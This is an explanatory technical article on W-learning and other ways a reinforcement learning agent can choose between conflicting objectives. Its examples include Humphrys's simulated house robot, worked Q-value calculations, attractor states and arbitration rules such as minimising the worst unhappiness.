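# W-learning and other ways for a reinforcement learning agent to choose between conflicting objectives

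## The problem of one agent with several objectives

A household robot might have to vacuum the floor, return to its charging point from time to time, and put out any fire it comes across. It can make only one move at a time, so when the dirt lies to the north and the fire to the south, no move serves both jobs, and the robot must choose between them at each step. W-learning makes this choice by training a separate learner for each job. At every step, the robot carries out the action of the learner whose predicted loss would be greatest if the robot did something else. Mark Humphrys introduced the method in *W-learning* (1995), at the University of Cambridge, as a way to control mobile robots.

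The test case in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) is a household robot in a simulated house on a grid. People cross the house from door to door and leave dirt behind them, and fires start at random and spread. The robot has to clean, recharge, put out fires, follow strangers and keep out of the family's way, and it must go close to a person to tell whether they are a stranger or family. None of these jobs is ever finished for good. Each interrupts the others, and the robot can only partly satisfy any of them.

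A robot can settle conflicts between its jobs with a fixed ranking, such as fire first, then people, then dirt. Humphrys wrote such a program by hand. It outscored a single learner trained on the robot's overall score, but it lost to all five of the systems with separate learners that he tested. A strict ranking misses opportunities, since a robot on its way to a fire may pass dirt that it could pick up with almost no delay. Humphrys tested the programs in one small artificial world with his own scoring scheme, so the result hardly proves that rankings always do badly, but it shows why one might want a rule that weighs the jobs afresh in each situation.

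### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step the agent (the whole system that acts) observes a state x, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state y. In the simulated house, the state consists of eight readings, including the direction of the nearest visible dirt, whether the vacuum bag is full, and the direction of the nearest smoke, with 1.2 million possible combinations. The agent has nine possible actions, since it can move in any of eight directions or stay put. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The standard theory treats the world as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

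The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less:

R = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Humphrys used γ = 0.6 for the house robot. A reward of 1 is worth 0.6 if it comes one step later and 0.36 if two steps later, so the robot is rather short-sighted.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way to find a good policy without a map of the world. The learner keeps a number Q(x,a), the Q-value, for each pair of state and action. It estimates the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state x and the learner's own best actions come after. Following each experience the learner shifts the estimate towards what has just happened:

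Q(x,a) ← (1 − α) Q(x,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(y,b) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the shift. The term max_b Q(y,b) is the highest Q-value in the new state, and the update uses it as an estimate of all the reward still to come.

Through repeated updates, a reward at the end of a path comes to affect the estimates for the earlier moves along it. Suppose a learner receives a reward of 1 whenever the robot picks up dirt. The robot is two squares west of the only piece in sight, and the learner's current estimate for moving east is 0.50. The robot moves east. It hasn't picked up the dirt yet, so r = 0. One more move will reach the dirt, so the best Q-value in the new square is 1. With γ = 0.6, the bracket is 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. With α = 0.5, the new estimate is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. Repeating the move from the same starting square gives 0.575, and further repeats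 bring the estimate closer to 0.6.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge to the correct values, and that always taking the action with the highest value is then an optimal policy. The proof requires a separate table entry for each pair and unlimited visits to every pair. The learning rates must also shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, which means that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A real robot can visit each pair only a limited number of times, so in practice the values are approximations.

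A learner that controls an agent alone needs Q-values only to rank its actions. If east has a higher Q-value than north, the size of the difference doesn't affect behaviour. Humphrys's idea was to use that difference. He writes in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that a reinforcement learner knows "what" it wants to do and also "how much" it wants to do it, where wanting an action more is shorthand for the action having a higher Q-value and so promising more reward. The Q-values therefore give both the learner's preferred action and the reward it can expect to lose if another action is taken instead.

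In his robot, the firefighting learner sometimes had little to lose by being overruled. When the smoke lay in one particular direction with a wall in between, its nine Q-values ranged only from 0.025 to 0.036. It could lose at most about 0.01 if another learner chose the action. By contrast, in one state with a stranger in sight, the learner that rewards keeping strangers in view had an estimated loss of about 0.5 from being overruled. A system that uses only each learner's preferred action cannot distinguish these cases.

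Using the learners' Q-values to choose between their actions has two problems. Each learner's Q-values are in the units of its own reward function, so a loss of 0.5 to one learner outweighs a loss of 0.4 to another only if the designer has scaled their rewards to be comparable. Q-values are also calculated on the assumption that the learner's own best actions will follow, which is doubtful when several learners take turns choosing the agent's actions.

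### One number, or several learners

One broad answer to conflicting objectives is to merge them. An objective is one thing the agent should achieve, expressed as its own reward function, and scalarisation turns several of them into a single number for the agent to optimise. Roijers, Vamplew and Whiteson (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a scalarisation function as one that projects multi-objective values to scalar ones. The most familiar is a weighted sum,

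r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_n r_n

where each reward weight w_i sets the influence of one objective. After that, ordinary Q-learning applies unchanged, which is a large part of the appeal.

Humphrys's overall score for the house robot is a merger of this kind. It gives 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt, and takes away 1 for getting in the way of the family and 0.1 for each step on which a stranger is in the house unseen. The first version also gave 1 point for arriving at the charging plug. Humphrys's automated search for high-scoring robots found one that kept jumping in and out of the plug. It averaged 29.590 points per 100 steps, and he had to cut the reward for the plug to 0.1. The learners inside that robot had separate rewards and never saw the overall score, so the fault lay in the score, which any competent optimiser could have exploited in the same way,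 and not in how the robot learned.

This sort of repair is routine. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe how engineers usually assign rewards and penalties, train the agent, watch what it does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They object that this search is half-blind and leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that belong to others, such as the government that owns a reservoir. They also object that merging the objectives makes the agent's choices harder to explain. With one merged value, a robot that smashed a vase could report only that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 points lower. With separate values, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the risk of hitting the dog by half a percentage point, a trade-off that a person can dispute. Weighted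 sums also have mathematical limits, but the explanation problem applies to any single merged number.

The other broad approach is to keep the objectives separate. Each objective has its own learner, which proposes an action, and when the proposals differ the agent needs arbitration, a procedure for deciding which one to carry out. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a case where the agent has to choose. A robot in a cat shelter reaches a junction with two hungry cats to feed, and one policy recommends turning left while the other recommends turning right, so averaging the two would not be useful. The policies in this system bid for control, whereas W-learning compares expected losses, but both methods choose between the proposals of separate policies, and an observer can see at any moment which objective is controlling the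 agent.

Separate learners also have less to learn, because each needs only the readings relevant to its own reward. None of the eight learners in the house robot deals with more than 30 states, while a learner that sees everything deals with 1.2 million. The designer still has to decide what the robot as a whole is for. Humphrys did not give the learners the overall score, but he still used it to judge which combination of learners made a good robot.

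Some policies can be compared without weighting the objectives. Suppose that in an hour policy A picks up 8 pieces of dirt and puts out 2 fires, while policy B picks up 6 and puts out 2. B is Pareto-dominated because A is at least as good on every objective and better on one, so nobody who cares about these two objectives has a reason to prefer B. Policy C picks up 5 pieces of dirt and puts out 4 fires, so neither A nor C dominates the other. The undominated policies form the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires a view of how much each objective matters. A scores higher than C, 10 to 9, if a fire counts the same as a piece of dirt, but C scores higher, 25 to 18, if a fire counts five times as much. In a weighted sum, the weights make that view explicit. An arbitration rule also settles the trade-off, but it does so one state at a time, and the overall balance becomes visible only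 when the agent runs.

### Two meanings of "multi-policy"

The word "multi-policy" causes some confusion. Shabadi and Mallik use it for a framework in which several policies inside one agent compete to control the same body, and they name W-learning as one of the closest earlier approaches. Deep W-Networks, the version of W-learning with neural networks, have this structure too. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) applies them to a web server, with one policy for keeping response time down, another for keeping configuration cost down, and a mechanism that chooses between their suggested actions.

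Much of the literature on multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguishes between single-policy and multi-policy methods, a distinction that *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) credits to Peter Vamplew and colleagues in 2011. A single-policy method looks for the best policy under one given trade-off, while a multi-policy method produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, from which users can select according to their preferences, as *TREX* (2026) explains. Some multi-policy methods, which *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) calls "outer loop" methods, run a single-policy algorithm many times with different settings.

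In that second sense, W-learning is a single-policy method, no matter how many learners it contains. Once the rewards are fixed and learning has settled, the agent has one way of behaving in each state. A user who wants more firefighting and less vacuuming cannot simply select another policy. Someone has to change the sizes of the rewards, and the learners then have to compete again until learning settles.

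### Where W-learning came from

The problem is older than reinforcement learning. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call it action selection: an animal that feeds must also watch for predators, so it has to switch its attention between the two. In one family of models, which goes back to Hull's work in the 1940s, each drive has a strength, and the strongest drive determines what the animal does. In *An abstract decentralised model of mind*, Humphrys treats W-learning as a model of this family. He objected that nobody had an algorithm for producing the strengths in the earlier models. Ethologists attributed them to evolution, and engineers had to set them by hand. He saw Q-values as a ready-made source of these numbers.

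The layout came from robotics. In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed building robots in layers, each a complete link from sensing to acting. A bottom layer might avoid obstacles and the next might look for food. The programmer decided when a higher layer could override a lower one. Humphrys removed this ranking and had the layers compete for control at every step. He called the competing modules "agents", much as Marvin Minsky had done in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a mind as a collection of simple parts. The title of a preprint by Humphrys (1995), *W-learning: A simple RL-based Society of Mind*, shows Minsky's influence. Since "agent" now usually means the whole system, "learner" is a clearer word for a module.

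Minsky had also warned that an animal will dither forever if the strength of its drives reflects need alone. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty, with food only in the north and water only in the south, walks north and starts to eat. As soon as its hunger drops slightly below its thirst, it sets off south, and it is starving again before it arrives. Humphrys replies in *Related work*, a chapter of his thesis, that discounting makes a learner's values reflect the distance to a reward as well as its size. Suppose a thirsty learner expects a reward of 1 for drinking, and overruling it delays the drink by one step. With γ = 0.6 and water within reach, it loses 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With the water one step further off, it loses 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24, and the loss keeps shrinking with distance. Nearby food therefore has an advantage over distant water, so the animal goes on eating for longer. This assumes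 a one-step delay, which would not hold if the water were about to dry up.

The April 1995 report set out the algorithm, sketched a proof that the competition settles down, and described a first test in a simulated world of food and predators. The Cambridge doctoral thesis *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning* (Humphrys, 1997) compared W-learning with other ways of using the same numbers and named W-learning's strategy "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness".

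## Training a separate learner for each objective

The designer of a W-learning agent starts by writing one reward function for each objective and deciding which of the agent's readings each learner will observe. For the house robot, Humphrys used eight learners. Five covered the jobs he wanted done. He added three more, for staying in open space, following walls and identifying people, on the reasoning that a useless learner would simply never win control. Each one receives a fixed positive reward for one kind of event and nothing otherwise:

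| Learner's job | Readings it observes | States | Event that brings a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up dirt | direction of dirt, whether the bag is full | 20 | picking up dirt |
| Recharge | direction of the plug | 10 | arriving at the plug |
| Stay in open space | direction of the nearest wall | 10 | losing sight of the wall |
| Follow walls | direction of the nearest wall | 10 | wall in the same direction as before |
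| Identify people | direction and identity of the nearest person | 30 | making an identification |
| Watch strangers | direction and identity of the nearest person | 30 | having a stranger in view |
| Avoid family | direction and identity of the nearest person | 30 | any step without family in the way |
| Put out fires | direction of smoke, whether a wall is in between | 20 | putting out a fire |

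A learner gives the same values to any two situations in which its readings are the same, so the choice of readings matters. The dirt learner observes the bag as well as the dirt, presumably because heading for dirt is of little use when the bag is full.

The eight tables cover 160 states in total, so with nine actions they hold 1,440 Q-values. A single table for the whole robot would need 10.8 million, more than Humphrys's computer could handle in 1996, so he approximated it with neural networks. The resulting single learner scored 6.285 points per 100 steps, compared with 8.612 for his hand-written ranking.

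Separate learners need far fewer states because the number of states multiplies with each new thing a learner has to track. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in 25 places, which makes 15,625 combinations. A food learner that ignores the wolf has only 625 states, as does a wolf learner that ignores the food. The food learner receives 1 for a meal and −0.1 for every other step, while the wolf learner receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step.

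Separate values can also be easier to learn when the state space stays the same size. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to estimate the value of positions on a 5 × 5 grid with five pieces of fruit. Some networks learned to predict the reward from the best route through all the fruit. Others learned to predict the sum of five simpler values, one for each fruit, based only on its distance. With exact values, the best-route target led to much better play. But after training on only 1,000 examples, the networks with the simpler target played better, and a separate output for each possible fruit position sped up training further. The advantage disappeared when the discount factor was close to 1, because of a fault in the summed values that can stop an agent from moving.

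### Learning from shared experience

All the learners can train on the same experience, no matter whose action the agent took. After each step, every learner i applies the Q-learning update to the action taken, using its own reward r_i and its own readings of the old state x and the new state y.

Suppose the robot moves east because the fire learner proposed it, and happens to pick up some dirt on the way. Both learners can use this move to improve their Q-tables. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.6. The dirt learner's estimate for east was 0.40. It receives a reward of 1, and its best Q-value in the new state is 0.20, so its estimate moves halfway towards 1 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 1.12 and reaches 0.76. The fire learner's estimate was 0.30. It receives no reward, but its best Q-value in the new state is 0.60, so its estimate moves halfway towards 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36 and reaches 0.33.

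Q-learning can train a separate learner for each objective because it is off-policy, so it can estimate the value of one policy from actions that another policy chose. Laroche and colleagues restate a theorem by Harm van Seijen and colleagues, which guarantees that all the learners' values converge under any fixed rule for combining their proposals. The theorem requires each learner's own readings to form a Markov process, in which the next reading depends only on the current one and the action.

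Small sets of readings often break that condition. Humphrys's dirt learner observes the direction of the dirt but not its distance, so whether a move east will reach the dirt depends on how far the robot has already come, which the learner can't observe. Its Q-values average over near and distant dirt, in proportions that depend on how the whole robot behaves.

Each learner also needs varied experience. If the fire learner chose every action during training, the dirt learner would encounter little dirt except on the way to fires. Designers usually address this by having the agent take some actions at random. Simpkins and Isbell started with random actions on 40 per cent of steps and steadily reduced the share during training.

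Since each learner's update uses its own best next action, its Q-values do not depend on which other learners are present (apart from the averaging just described). A designer can therefore train a learner separately and add it later. *Deep W-Networks* (Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic, 2022) lists this among the advantages of its neural-network version, in which a designer can add, switch off or change one policy without retraining the others. If the arbitration rule works directly from the Q-values, the agent has nothing to relearn when the set of learners changes. If it uses stored W-values (running estimates of how much each learner loses when the agent follows another), only those need to adjust. A new learner's rewards must still be on a scale comparable to the others'.

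### Why the values come before arbitration

W-learning calculates losses from Q-values, so the Q-values should be roughly right before the learners start competing. If the fire learner's table is still full of zeros, all its actions have the same value, so its estimated loss is zero and any learner with a positive loss overrules it. The robot then reaches fires only by accident, and the fire learner takes a very long time to improve its Q-values.

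Humphrys therefore treats the Q-values as already learned when the competition begins, and Deep W-Networks delay training the W-values for the same reason. This order also avoids wasted work, because a learner needs to learn its Q-values only once, while its losses change every time a different learner becomes the leader.

### The false assumption of future control

Each of these updates includes the term max_b Q_i(y,b), which assumes that the agent will take learner i's best action at every later step. This assumption is safe when learner i controls the agent alone. When several learners share control, it holds only if learner i wins all the later decisions that affect its rewards, or the others happen to choose actions that are equally good for it. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this mistake the "illusion of control", a term it takes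 from Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars.

A constructed example with two learners, A and B, shows the damage. There is no discounting, so γ = 1. The agent starts in state s1 and can go right or left. Going right ends the episode and gives B a reward of 5. Going left brings no reward and leads to state s2, where the agent takes one last step. A's preferred step gives A 10 and costs B 12, while B's preferred step gives both of them 0. The agent can therefore end up with three results:

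| Path | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 5 |
| Left, then A's step | 10 | −12 |
| Left, then B's step | 0 | 0 |

In s2, A loses 10 if the agent takes B's step, and B loses 12 if the agent takes A's step. B would lose more, so W-learning gives B control of s2.

In s1, A's Q-value for going left is 10, because Q-learning assumes that A will also choose the next action. Its Q-value for going right is 0, so A loses 10 if it is overruled. B's Q-values are 5 for right and 0 for left, so its loss is 5. A wins and the agent goes left. B then wins s2, and the result is (0,0).

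Going right would have given (0,5), which is just as good for A and better for B. The agent has followed a Pareto-dominated policy, even though it applied its rule correctly to the values it had. Further training would not help, since both tables have already converged. A's value of 10 is what A could earn if it also controlled s2, which it does not.

Comparing losses does not cause the problem, because the summed-values rule leads to the same result. This rule adds up all the learners' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. In s1, left would score 10 + 0 = 10 and right 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent would again go left. In s2, A's step would score 10 − 12 = −2 and B's step 0, so the agent would take B's step and finish with (0,0).

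A lower discount factor reduces the effect of the false assumption, because it gives less weight to later steps that the learner may not control. With γ = 0.4, A's loss in s1 falls to 4, B wins with 5, and the agent goes right. Humphrys's γ of 0.6 would not be low enough here, since A's loss would still be 6. In general, though, the false assumption matters much less with a γ of 0.6 than with 0.9, because a reward five steps away counts for about 8 per cent of its full value instead of 59 per cent. His five successful systems with separate learners all used Q-learning, so an agent can still work well in practice despite the false assumption.

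### An agent that never moves

The same assumption can have a stranger effect when values are summed. Suppose an agent on an open grid has four goals, one in each direction, all at the same distance and with the same reward. Each goal has its own learner. The agent can move one square in any of the four directions or stay where it is, and γ = 0.9.

Each learner's Q-value for staying is calculated as if the agent will set off towards that learner's goal on the next step. Staying therefore delays each goal by one step, which multiplies its value by 0.9. If we leave out a common factor for the distance, the Q-values for staying add up to 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

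If the agent moves north, the northern goal keeps its full value of 1. Reaching any of the other three goals now takes two more steps than if the agent had headed straight for it, one to move north and one to return, so each is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43, and the other three directions give the same total by symmetry.

Staying has the highest score. Because it leaves the agent in the same state, it scores highest on the next step too, and the agent never moves. Each of the four learners calculates its values as if the agent will head for that learner's goal next, which can be true for only one of them.

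This happens at ordinary discount factors. Staying scores higher than moving whenever the discount factor γ satisfies 4γ > 1 + 3γ², which is true for every γ between 1/3 and 1. At Humphrys's value of 0.6, staying scores 2.4 and moving scores 2.08.

A W-learning agent does move in this situation, because it only carries out actions that some learner prefers, and no learner here prefers to stay. The four losses are equal at first, so the choice of direction is arbitrary. If the agent goes north, the northern goal becomes nearer than the others, so its learner would lose the most from a detour and keeps control until the agent arrives. The Q-values still contain the false assumption, as the example with s1 and s2 showed, but it does not cause this kind of freezing.

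Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. They compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between food and water because it cannot choose. They note that tossing a coin would save the donkey, because its options are equally good. But in an attractor, doing nothing scores strictly higher than either option, so breaking ties at random makes no difference.

An agent can get stuck even if it has no action for staying still. In one example, there is a wall to the south and a piece of fruit in each of the other three directions. For any γ above 0.5, the highest-scoring action is to go south, so the agent pushes against the wall forever. An agent can also wander around a group of such states without finishing any of its jobs.

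Attractors provably cannot occur under either of two conditions. The first is that no action is worse for any learner than wasting a turn. This may hold when the agent is scheduling resources among several tasks, but it fails in navigation, where a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. The second is that the task is deterministic and has no negative rewards, the agent can undo every move, and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four moves the limit is 1/3, which is also the value at which the agent with four goals starts to move.

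They also tested the problem in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. Pac-Boy collects fruit in a maze with 76 positions while two ghosts move at random. It receives a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit and loses 10 if a ghost touches it. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, but a fruit learner observes only Pac-Boy's position and whether its own piece of fruit is still there.

With Q-learning, summed values and γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple single learner. With γ = 0.4, slightly above the guaranteed limit, it played almost perfectly. Short-sightedness does little harm in this game because going to the nearest fruit is nearly always a good plan. It did serious harm when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, because the learners could no longer detect the heavily discounted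 value of distant fruit.

### Learning the value of what the whole agent does

In 2003, Sprague and Ballard warned that policies that are optimal separately may perform badly when merged. They proposed training each learner in the context of the whole task, using a modular version of the Sarsa algorithm called GM-Sarsa(0). Russell and Zimdars proposed much the same remedy that year and called it Q-decomposition. Simpkins and Isbell regard the two methods as equivalent.

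Sarsa is named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. It changes only the last term of the Q-learning update:

Q_i(x,a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(x,a) + α [ r_i + γ Q_i(y,a′) ]

Here a′ is the action that the whole agent takes in the new state y, whichever learner proposed it. Q_i now estimates how much reward learner i will receive given how the agent actually behaves. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of Q-decomposition in which a′ is the action with the highest summed value, which is the action the agent takes except when it is exploring at random.

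In the example with A and B, this changes the values in s1. The step in s2 is the last one, so the values there stay the same and B still wins. A's value for going left in s1 is now 0, because that is what A receives after B's step in s2. A's value for going right is also 0, so A has nothing to lose. B still has 5 for right and 0 for left, so under W-learning B wins and the agent goes right. The agent also goes right under the summed-values rule, where right scores 5 and left scores 0. Both rules now lead to (0,5).

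The remedy also gets the agent with four goals moving. While the agent stands still, it receives no reward, and its next action is to stand still again. Each update therefore moves a learner's value for staying towards 0.9 times its current level, so the value falls towards zero. Eventually one of the moves has a higher total than staying.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that the summed-values rule works in general. If the agent's overall reward is the sum of the learners' rewards, and every learner evaluates the same policy, then their Q-values add up to the Q-value of the overall reward under that policy. The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and the result also holds for weighted sums.

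Q-learning breaks the condition because each learner evaluates its own policy. In s2, A's best value is 10 and B's is 0, which add up to 10, but no single step gives A 10 and B 0. The best total the agent can achieve there is 0. The sum of the separate maximums is never less than the maximum of the sums, and it is greater whenever the learners disagree about the best action. With Sarsa-style updates, all the learners evaluate the policy that the agent is following. Laroche and colleagues show that if each learner also observes the full state, the summed values satisfy the same equation as the optimal Q-values of a single learner trained on the total reward.

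Later researchers have kept this design. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes learning a separate set of Q-values for each part of the reward and emphasises that the updates must use the whole agent's policy. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, study the related practice of approximating the value of a system of agents as a sum of local values, one for each agent.

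The proof covers neither W-learning, which does not try to maximise a sum, nor strict priorities. For strict priorities, *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition* has to transform the learners' values before adding them, so that a less important objective cannot outweigh a more important one.

Using Sarsa also gives up some of the independence that made separate learners attractive. Suppose the designer removes B from the example. With Q-learning, A's table already has a value of 10 for going left, so the agent immediately starts collecting that reward. With Sarsa, the table has 0 for both directions, because B always used to take control in s2. A has to relearn the value of going left, although neither its own reward nor the environment has changed.

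Under W-learning, the agent also can't finish learning the Q-values before the competition starts. A's value for going left depends on which learner controls s2. That depends on the losses in s2, which the agent calculates from Q-values. The Q-values and the losses therefore have to converge together, and a change of leader in one state can alter the values in every state that leads to it.

Small sets of readings also cause a problem because a learner needs to know what the other learners are responding to in order to estimate what the whole agent will do next. For example, a fruit learner that does not observe the ghosts cannot tell when Pac-Boy is about to run away from one. Laroche and colleagues criticise both of the 2003 papers on this point. They argue that Russell and Zimdars did not allow learners to train on partial states, while Sprague and Ballard allowed this without acknowledging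 that it may prevent convergence.

Their own version, empathic planning, has each learner predict the whole agent's next action from its own observations. It isn't guaranteed to converge when those observations are incomplete, but in their experiments it always did. In Pac-Boy with γ = 0.9, it learned to play almost perfectly within 10 training rounds, although it had some trouble collecting the last few pieces of fruit. With noisy rewards, it did better than Q-learning with a low discount factor, even when the noise in its own rewards had 100 times the variance.

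They also tested a simpler compromise, in which each learner assumes that all later actions will be random. This makes the learners independent again and rules out attractors. In the example with A and B, going left would be worth 5 to A and −6 to B. The total is −1, so an agent that sums the values would correctly go right. But this assumption also makes the agent too cautious. It avoids narrow bridges, for example, because a random walker would probably fall off, and in the maze it was poor at collecting fruit near the ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues still used this approach successfully in Ms. Pac-Man, one of the hardest Atari games, by dividing it into hundreds of small tasks and training a learner for each.

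## Rules for choosing between the learners' actions

After training, if all the learners choose from the same set of actions, the agent can look up each learner's estimated value for each action in any state. It then needs a rule for choosing one action based on these values. In a made-up example with three learners, A gives its highest value to action a, B to b and C to c.

| Action | Q_A | Q_B | Q_C | Total |
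|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | 5 | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| b | 7 | 10 | 9 | 26 |
| c | 10 | 9 | 10 | 29 |

Action c is best for C and gives A and B each only 1 less than their own preferred actions would. Some reasonable-looking rules still don't select it.

### Four rules

Humphrys defines four rules and names them after the "happiness" and "unhappiness" of the learners. A learner's happiness is its Q-value, and its unhappiness is how much it loses when the agent takes an action other than the one the learner prefers. Missing a reward counts as a loss, just as incurring a penalty does. In the formulas below, a_i is learner i's preferred action, max_i is the largest value among the learners, and Σ_i is the sum over all of them.

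| Rule | Formula | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the best happiness (largest-value rule) | max_a max_i Q_i(x,a) | a |
| Minimise the worst unhappiness | min_a max_i [Q_i(x,a_i) − Q_i(x,a)] | c |
| Maximise collective happiness (summed-values rule) | max_a Σ_i Q_i(x,a) | c |
| Minimise collective unhappiness | min_a Σ_i [Q_i(x,a_i) − Q_i(x,a)] | c |

The largest-value rule chooses the action with the highest Q-value of any learner. Here that is a, which A values at 11, even though a gives B only half of what b would. Humphrys, in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)*, compares the rule to a "Nietzschean" principle in welfare economics, which judges an arrangement by how well its best-off member does. The rule favours single-mindedness because a learner's Q-values rise as its reward gets closer, so a learner that has control tends to keep it until it reaches the reward.

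The largest-value rule can miss good compromises. To apply Humphrys's numbers to the robot, suppose the fire learner assigns a value of 1.1 to going straight ahead and 1 to a slight detour, while the dirt learner assigns them 0 and 0.9. The rule sends the robot straight ahead because 1.1 is the highest value, even though the detour would be only 0.1 worse for the fire learner and 0.9 better for the dirt learner.

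Larger rewards for the dirt learner would let it win in this state, but they would also raise its Q-values in every other state. Suppose that in another state the positions are reversed, so the dirt learner expects 1.1 from going straight ahead and the fire learner needs the detour. The larger rewards would make it even harder for the fire learner to win there, so no single setting of the rewards produces both detours under this rule.

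A learner can also have high Q-values when its choice of action matters little. The house robot's family learner receives a reward on every step when the robot is not in the family's way. If that reward is 1 and γ = 0.6, its Q-value for every action is close to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 when nobody is around. A dirt learner about to pick up the only piece of dirt in sight may have a highest Q-value of little more than 1. The largest-value rule would give control to the family learner, although all nine actions are equally good for it.

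Minimising the worst unhappiness avoids this by working with losses. For each action, the agent finds the learner that would lose the most, and it then picks the action for which this worst loss is smallest. These are the losses in the example:

| Action | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| b | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule picks c. It would also send the robot on both detours, since the worst loss is 0.1 if the robot takes a detour and 0.9 if it doesn't. Humphrys calls this behaviour opportunism. One learner usually controls the agent, but the agent leaves its course slightly when another learner has much to gain.

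A similar-looking rule maximises the smallest Q-value, in line with John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off member. Humphrys rejects it because one learner with very low Q-values can determine the choice by itself. If the example had a fourth learner with Q-values of 0.1 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.1 for c, that learner would have the smallest Q-value for every action, so the agent would pick b to gain it an extra 0.1. Under the rule based on losses, the fourth learner makes no difference and the agent still picks c.

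The two collective rules are equivalent when the learners share the same actions. If every learner could have its preferred action, their Q-values would total 11 + 10 + 10 = 31. An action's total loss is 31 minus its total Q-value, which gives 5.5 for a, 5 for b and 2 for c. The action with the lowest total loss therefore always has the highest total Q-value. In economics, this is the utilitarian principle, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare.

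The summed-values rule and the rule that minimises the worst unhappiness can both pick a compromise, an action that no learner prefers. If we remove C from the example, both rules still pick c, although A prefers a and B prefers b. The largest-value rule can't do this, because the highest Q-value always belongs to some learner's preferred action. None of the rules blends the learners' actions. As Humphrys notes in *Summary*, averaging makes sense only for certain kinds of action, such as motor speeds.

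A compromise can save a learner from a disastrous outcome, but an agent that always compromised would never finish anything. Humphrys expects the collective rules to cause this problem, and the agent that stood still between four goals is an extreme case. Minimising the worst unhappiness is less likely to cause it, because a learner can still get its preferred action when that action is far better for it than any other.

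### Negotiated W-learning

W-learning follows a slightly different procedure from the formula for the worst unhappiness. It considers only the actions that learners propose, and it finds a winner by letting learners overtake one another. Ordinary W-learning does this over many visits to the same state. When learners share the same actions, however, each one already has a Q-value for the leader's action and can calculate its loss at once. The agent can then complete the whole competition within a single time step, in a procedure that Humphrys calls Negotiated W-learning:

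1. Choose a learner k at random as the first leader and set W_k = 0.
2. For every other learner i, calculate its loss under the leader's action, W_i = Q_i(x,a_i) − Q_i(x,a_k).
3. If the largest of these losses is greater than W_k, make that learner the new leader. It keeps this loss as its W-value. Return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, carry out the leader's action.

Despite the name, the agent learns nothing during the negotiation. The W-values are temporary numbers, and it discards them after each step.

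In the example, suppose A leads first. Under action a, B loses 5 and C loses 0.5, so B takes the lead with a W-value of 5. Under action b, A loses 4 and C loses 1. Neither loss exceeds 5, so the agent carries out b.

If B leads first, its W-value is 0. A would lose 4 under b, so it takes the lead with a W-value of 4. B would lose 5 under a, which is more than 4, so it takes the lead back with a W-value of 5 and wins.

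If C leads first, A and B each lose 1, so the agent has to break a tie. If A takes the lead, B overtakes it with 5 and wins. If B takes the lead, B's W-value is only 1, so A overtakes it with 4, and B then retakes the lead with 5. The negotiation therefore ends at b whichever learner leads first.

The longest of these runs has four leaders, C, B, A and B again, which is the most possible with three learners. With n learners, a negotiation has at most n + 1 rounds, counting one round for each leader, because every new leader must have a larger loss than the one before. Once B has lost the lead to A's loss of 4, it can return only with a W-value above 4. No learner loses more than 4 under b, so none can overtake B a second time. Each learner can therefore lose the lead only once, which allows at most n changes of leader.

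The house robot has eight learners, so a negotiation can take up to nine rounds, but it usually took far fewer. Over 39,944 steps, Humphrys found that 68 per cent of negotiations took two rounds and 30 per cent took three. None took more than five, and the average was 2.3.

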